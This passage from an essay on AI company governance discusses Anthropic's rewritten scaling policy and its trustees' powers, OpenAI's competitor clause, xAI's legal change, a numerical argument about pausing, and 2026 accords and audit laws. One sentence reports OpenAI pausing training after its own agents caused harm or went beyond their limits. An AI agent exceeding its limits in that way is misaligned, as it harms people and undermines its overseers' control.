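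The rewrite did give the trustees one important new power. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board and the Trust. But if they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model, and it covers the same argument Anthropic gave for dropping its promise.

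The trustees' power has limits. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument about competitors played "a major role", so the executives who approve the report will probably decide. Risk Reports do not accompany every release, so a model could be on sale before the trustees vote on the report that covers it. The board could also remove the rule without the Trust's approval, as long as it consulted the Trust first.

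On 29 April, 15 days after the announcement of the Trust's majority, Anthropic strengthened the trustees' position again. According to Anthropic's policy change log, the trustees can now demand an outside review of any Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receive regular briefings. The timing may be a coincidence, but the change is useful because trustees with little background in technical AI safety can now have an expert check what managers tell them. The log, which runs to late May, does not record the trustees using any of these powers.

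### OpenAI's clause and xAI's change of form

OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors ten months earlier, when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

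OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy in one respect, since it applies only after a competitor has released something, whereas Anthropic can go ahead if it expects a careless competitor to catch up. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could also refuse to lower the standard, since nothing in the clause requires it to accept a lower one.

Elon Musk's company xAI gave up its legal commitment to a public mission. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public learned of the change more than a year after it happened. There is no evidence that competition caused it, and the status had given outsiders little power. But a PBC's owners can vote to change its legal form, so the form protects a mission only if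 somebody who cares about it can block that vote, and no foundation or trust had that power at xAI.

### Why a loyal director might vote against a pause

A fiduciary owes loyalty to beneficiaries, and a promise made for their benefit can later harm them. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, are building similar models, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing severe harm this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%.

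Alder's directors consider a one-year pause, which would reduce their own firm's risk to zero. But Birch would win Alder's customers and investors, and could use the money to train bigger models sooner. Birch would also lose the benefit of Alder's safety research. The result depends on how much more dangerous Birch becomes:

| Decision | Alder's risk | Birch's risk | Chance of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
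| Both continue | 1% | 1% | About 2% |
| Alder pauses, and Birch's risk rises moderately | 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Alder pauses, and Birch's risk rises sharply | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Both pause | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alder gave up its sales to remove a full percentage point of risk. If Birch's risk rises to 1.6%, the pause still helps, but it removes only 0.4 points. If Birch's risk rises above about 2%, the pause makes the public less safe. A director who cared only about the public would then have to vote against pausing, even if Alder had promised to do it.

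The case for pausing gets weaker as a firm gets safer. If Alder's risk were 0.5% and Birch's 1.5%, the total would still be about 2%, but Birch's risk would have to rise by only a third to cancel out the benefit of Alder's pause. This is why the argument against pausing appeals to a company that considers itself the most careful in its industry.

A short pause is easier to defend than a long one. Few customers would switch suppliers over a two-week delay, so Birch's risk would hardly change. Karnofsky was thinking of a halt that might last years. Figures that justify refusing such a halt may not justify refusing another month of tests.

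The calculation also leaves out how governments and competitors might react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted action on the wider problem. If Alder's pause persuaded a regulator to inspect Birch, Birch's risk could fall. Karnofsky doubts that a pause would work this way while the evidence is ambiguous, and expects people would mostly see it as a false alarm. He thinks pausing alone could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to it in advance.

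### Why every firm can make the same argument

Birch's directors can do the same calculation and conclude that they must continue because of Alder. Both firms then continue, and the public still faces a 2% risk that both boards would have liked to remove. Each board can honestly say that it did its best given what the other was doing.

The key figure, how much riskier Birch would become, is also a guess, because nobody can measure it. The people estimating it at Alder would lose money if the estimate came out low. Mowshowitz expects competitors to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead when stopping is expensive. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long and costly pause.

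Judging a company by its competitors also means that every developer can meet the standard even if none is safe, a weakness seen in the American Airlines pension case.

Habryka objects that Anthropic never made a real commitment if it could rewrite the policy whenever keeping it became burdensome. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had defended the old policy, replied that he had said only that its conditions for pausing were clear, not that they would never change. Habryka is more persuasive about the word "commitment". Habryka still thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though it should answer for the broken promise.

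Williams and Freund reached a similar view after a negative first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest change over a promise the company would not keep. But they feared that other developers would copy the weaker promise and not the new reports. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for laws to solve it.

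A board that accepts the argument about competitors can make that argument harder to abuse. It could require managers to write down their estimate of the competitor's response before they see the sales forecast, and have an outsider check the estimate. It could also set a date to compare the estimate with what the competitor did. Pension trustees have a continuing duty to review earlier decisions in this way, and Anthropic's rule on Trust approval could provide the occasion for such a review.

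### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

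Anthropic took the same position with investors. Mowshowitz concludes from its October stock market filing that the company will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone. He also reports that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if this plan fails. A shareholder who read this could reasonably complain if the company later stopped that work while its competitors continued, though the directors of a public benefit corporation could still defend the decision.

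The promise that both companies made is the least demanding part of Amodei's proposal, because evaluators do not slow anything down unless somebody acts on their findings. Their value to a board depends on whether they can report directly to directors or trustees. If their findings go first to the managers who want to release the model, the board will still depend on those managers for information.

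Coordinating the pace is harder because competitors that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law. A joint slowdown would probably need a government's approval or a statute, and it would not cover developers who did not join. In the Associated Press story that Boston 25 News carried, Sarah Kreps of Cornell asked whether competition from open-source Chinese models would lead American companies to rethink some of their protections.

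Still, one company can sometimes slow down alone. In 2026, OpenAI paused training and shelved a model after its own agents had caused harm or gone beyond their limits. In those cases the danger was visible and the company faced much of the blame. The argument about competitors is strongest when the danger is uncertain and would fall mainly on other people, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to check it.

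### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

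The requirement for a board committee adds little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both already had one for safety. It matters more for a signatory without one, and resembles the committee that Fan and Nguyen wanted state law to impose. A director on such a committee could at least cite the accord when asking for test results. But a company that ignored the accord would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

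Laws can bind a developer that would rather not take part. Laws in California and New York and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says policies like its own helped shape these rules. Directors can use the published plans to compare their company's promises with those of its competitors, but they cannot tell from the plans whether the competitors keep their promises. Illinois has gone further with a law on audits.

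Audits could also make Anthropic's remaining promises to delay more useful. The company must match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence that every competitor can make a good safety argument, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. An auditor who examined every leading developer by the same standard and published the results could supply that evidence. Anthropic's board and trustees would then find it much harder to say that they did not know what the company's competitors were doing.
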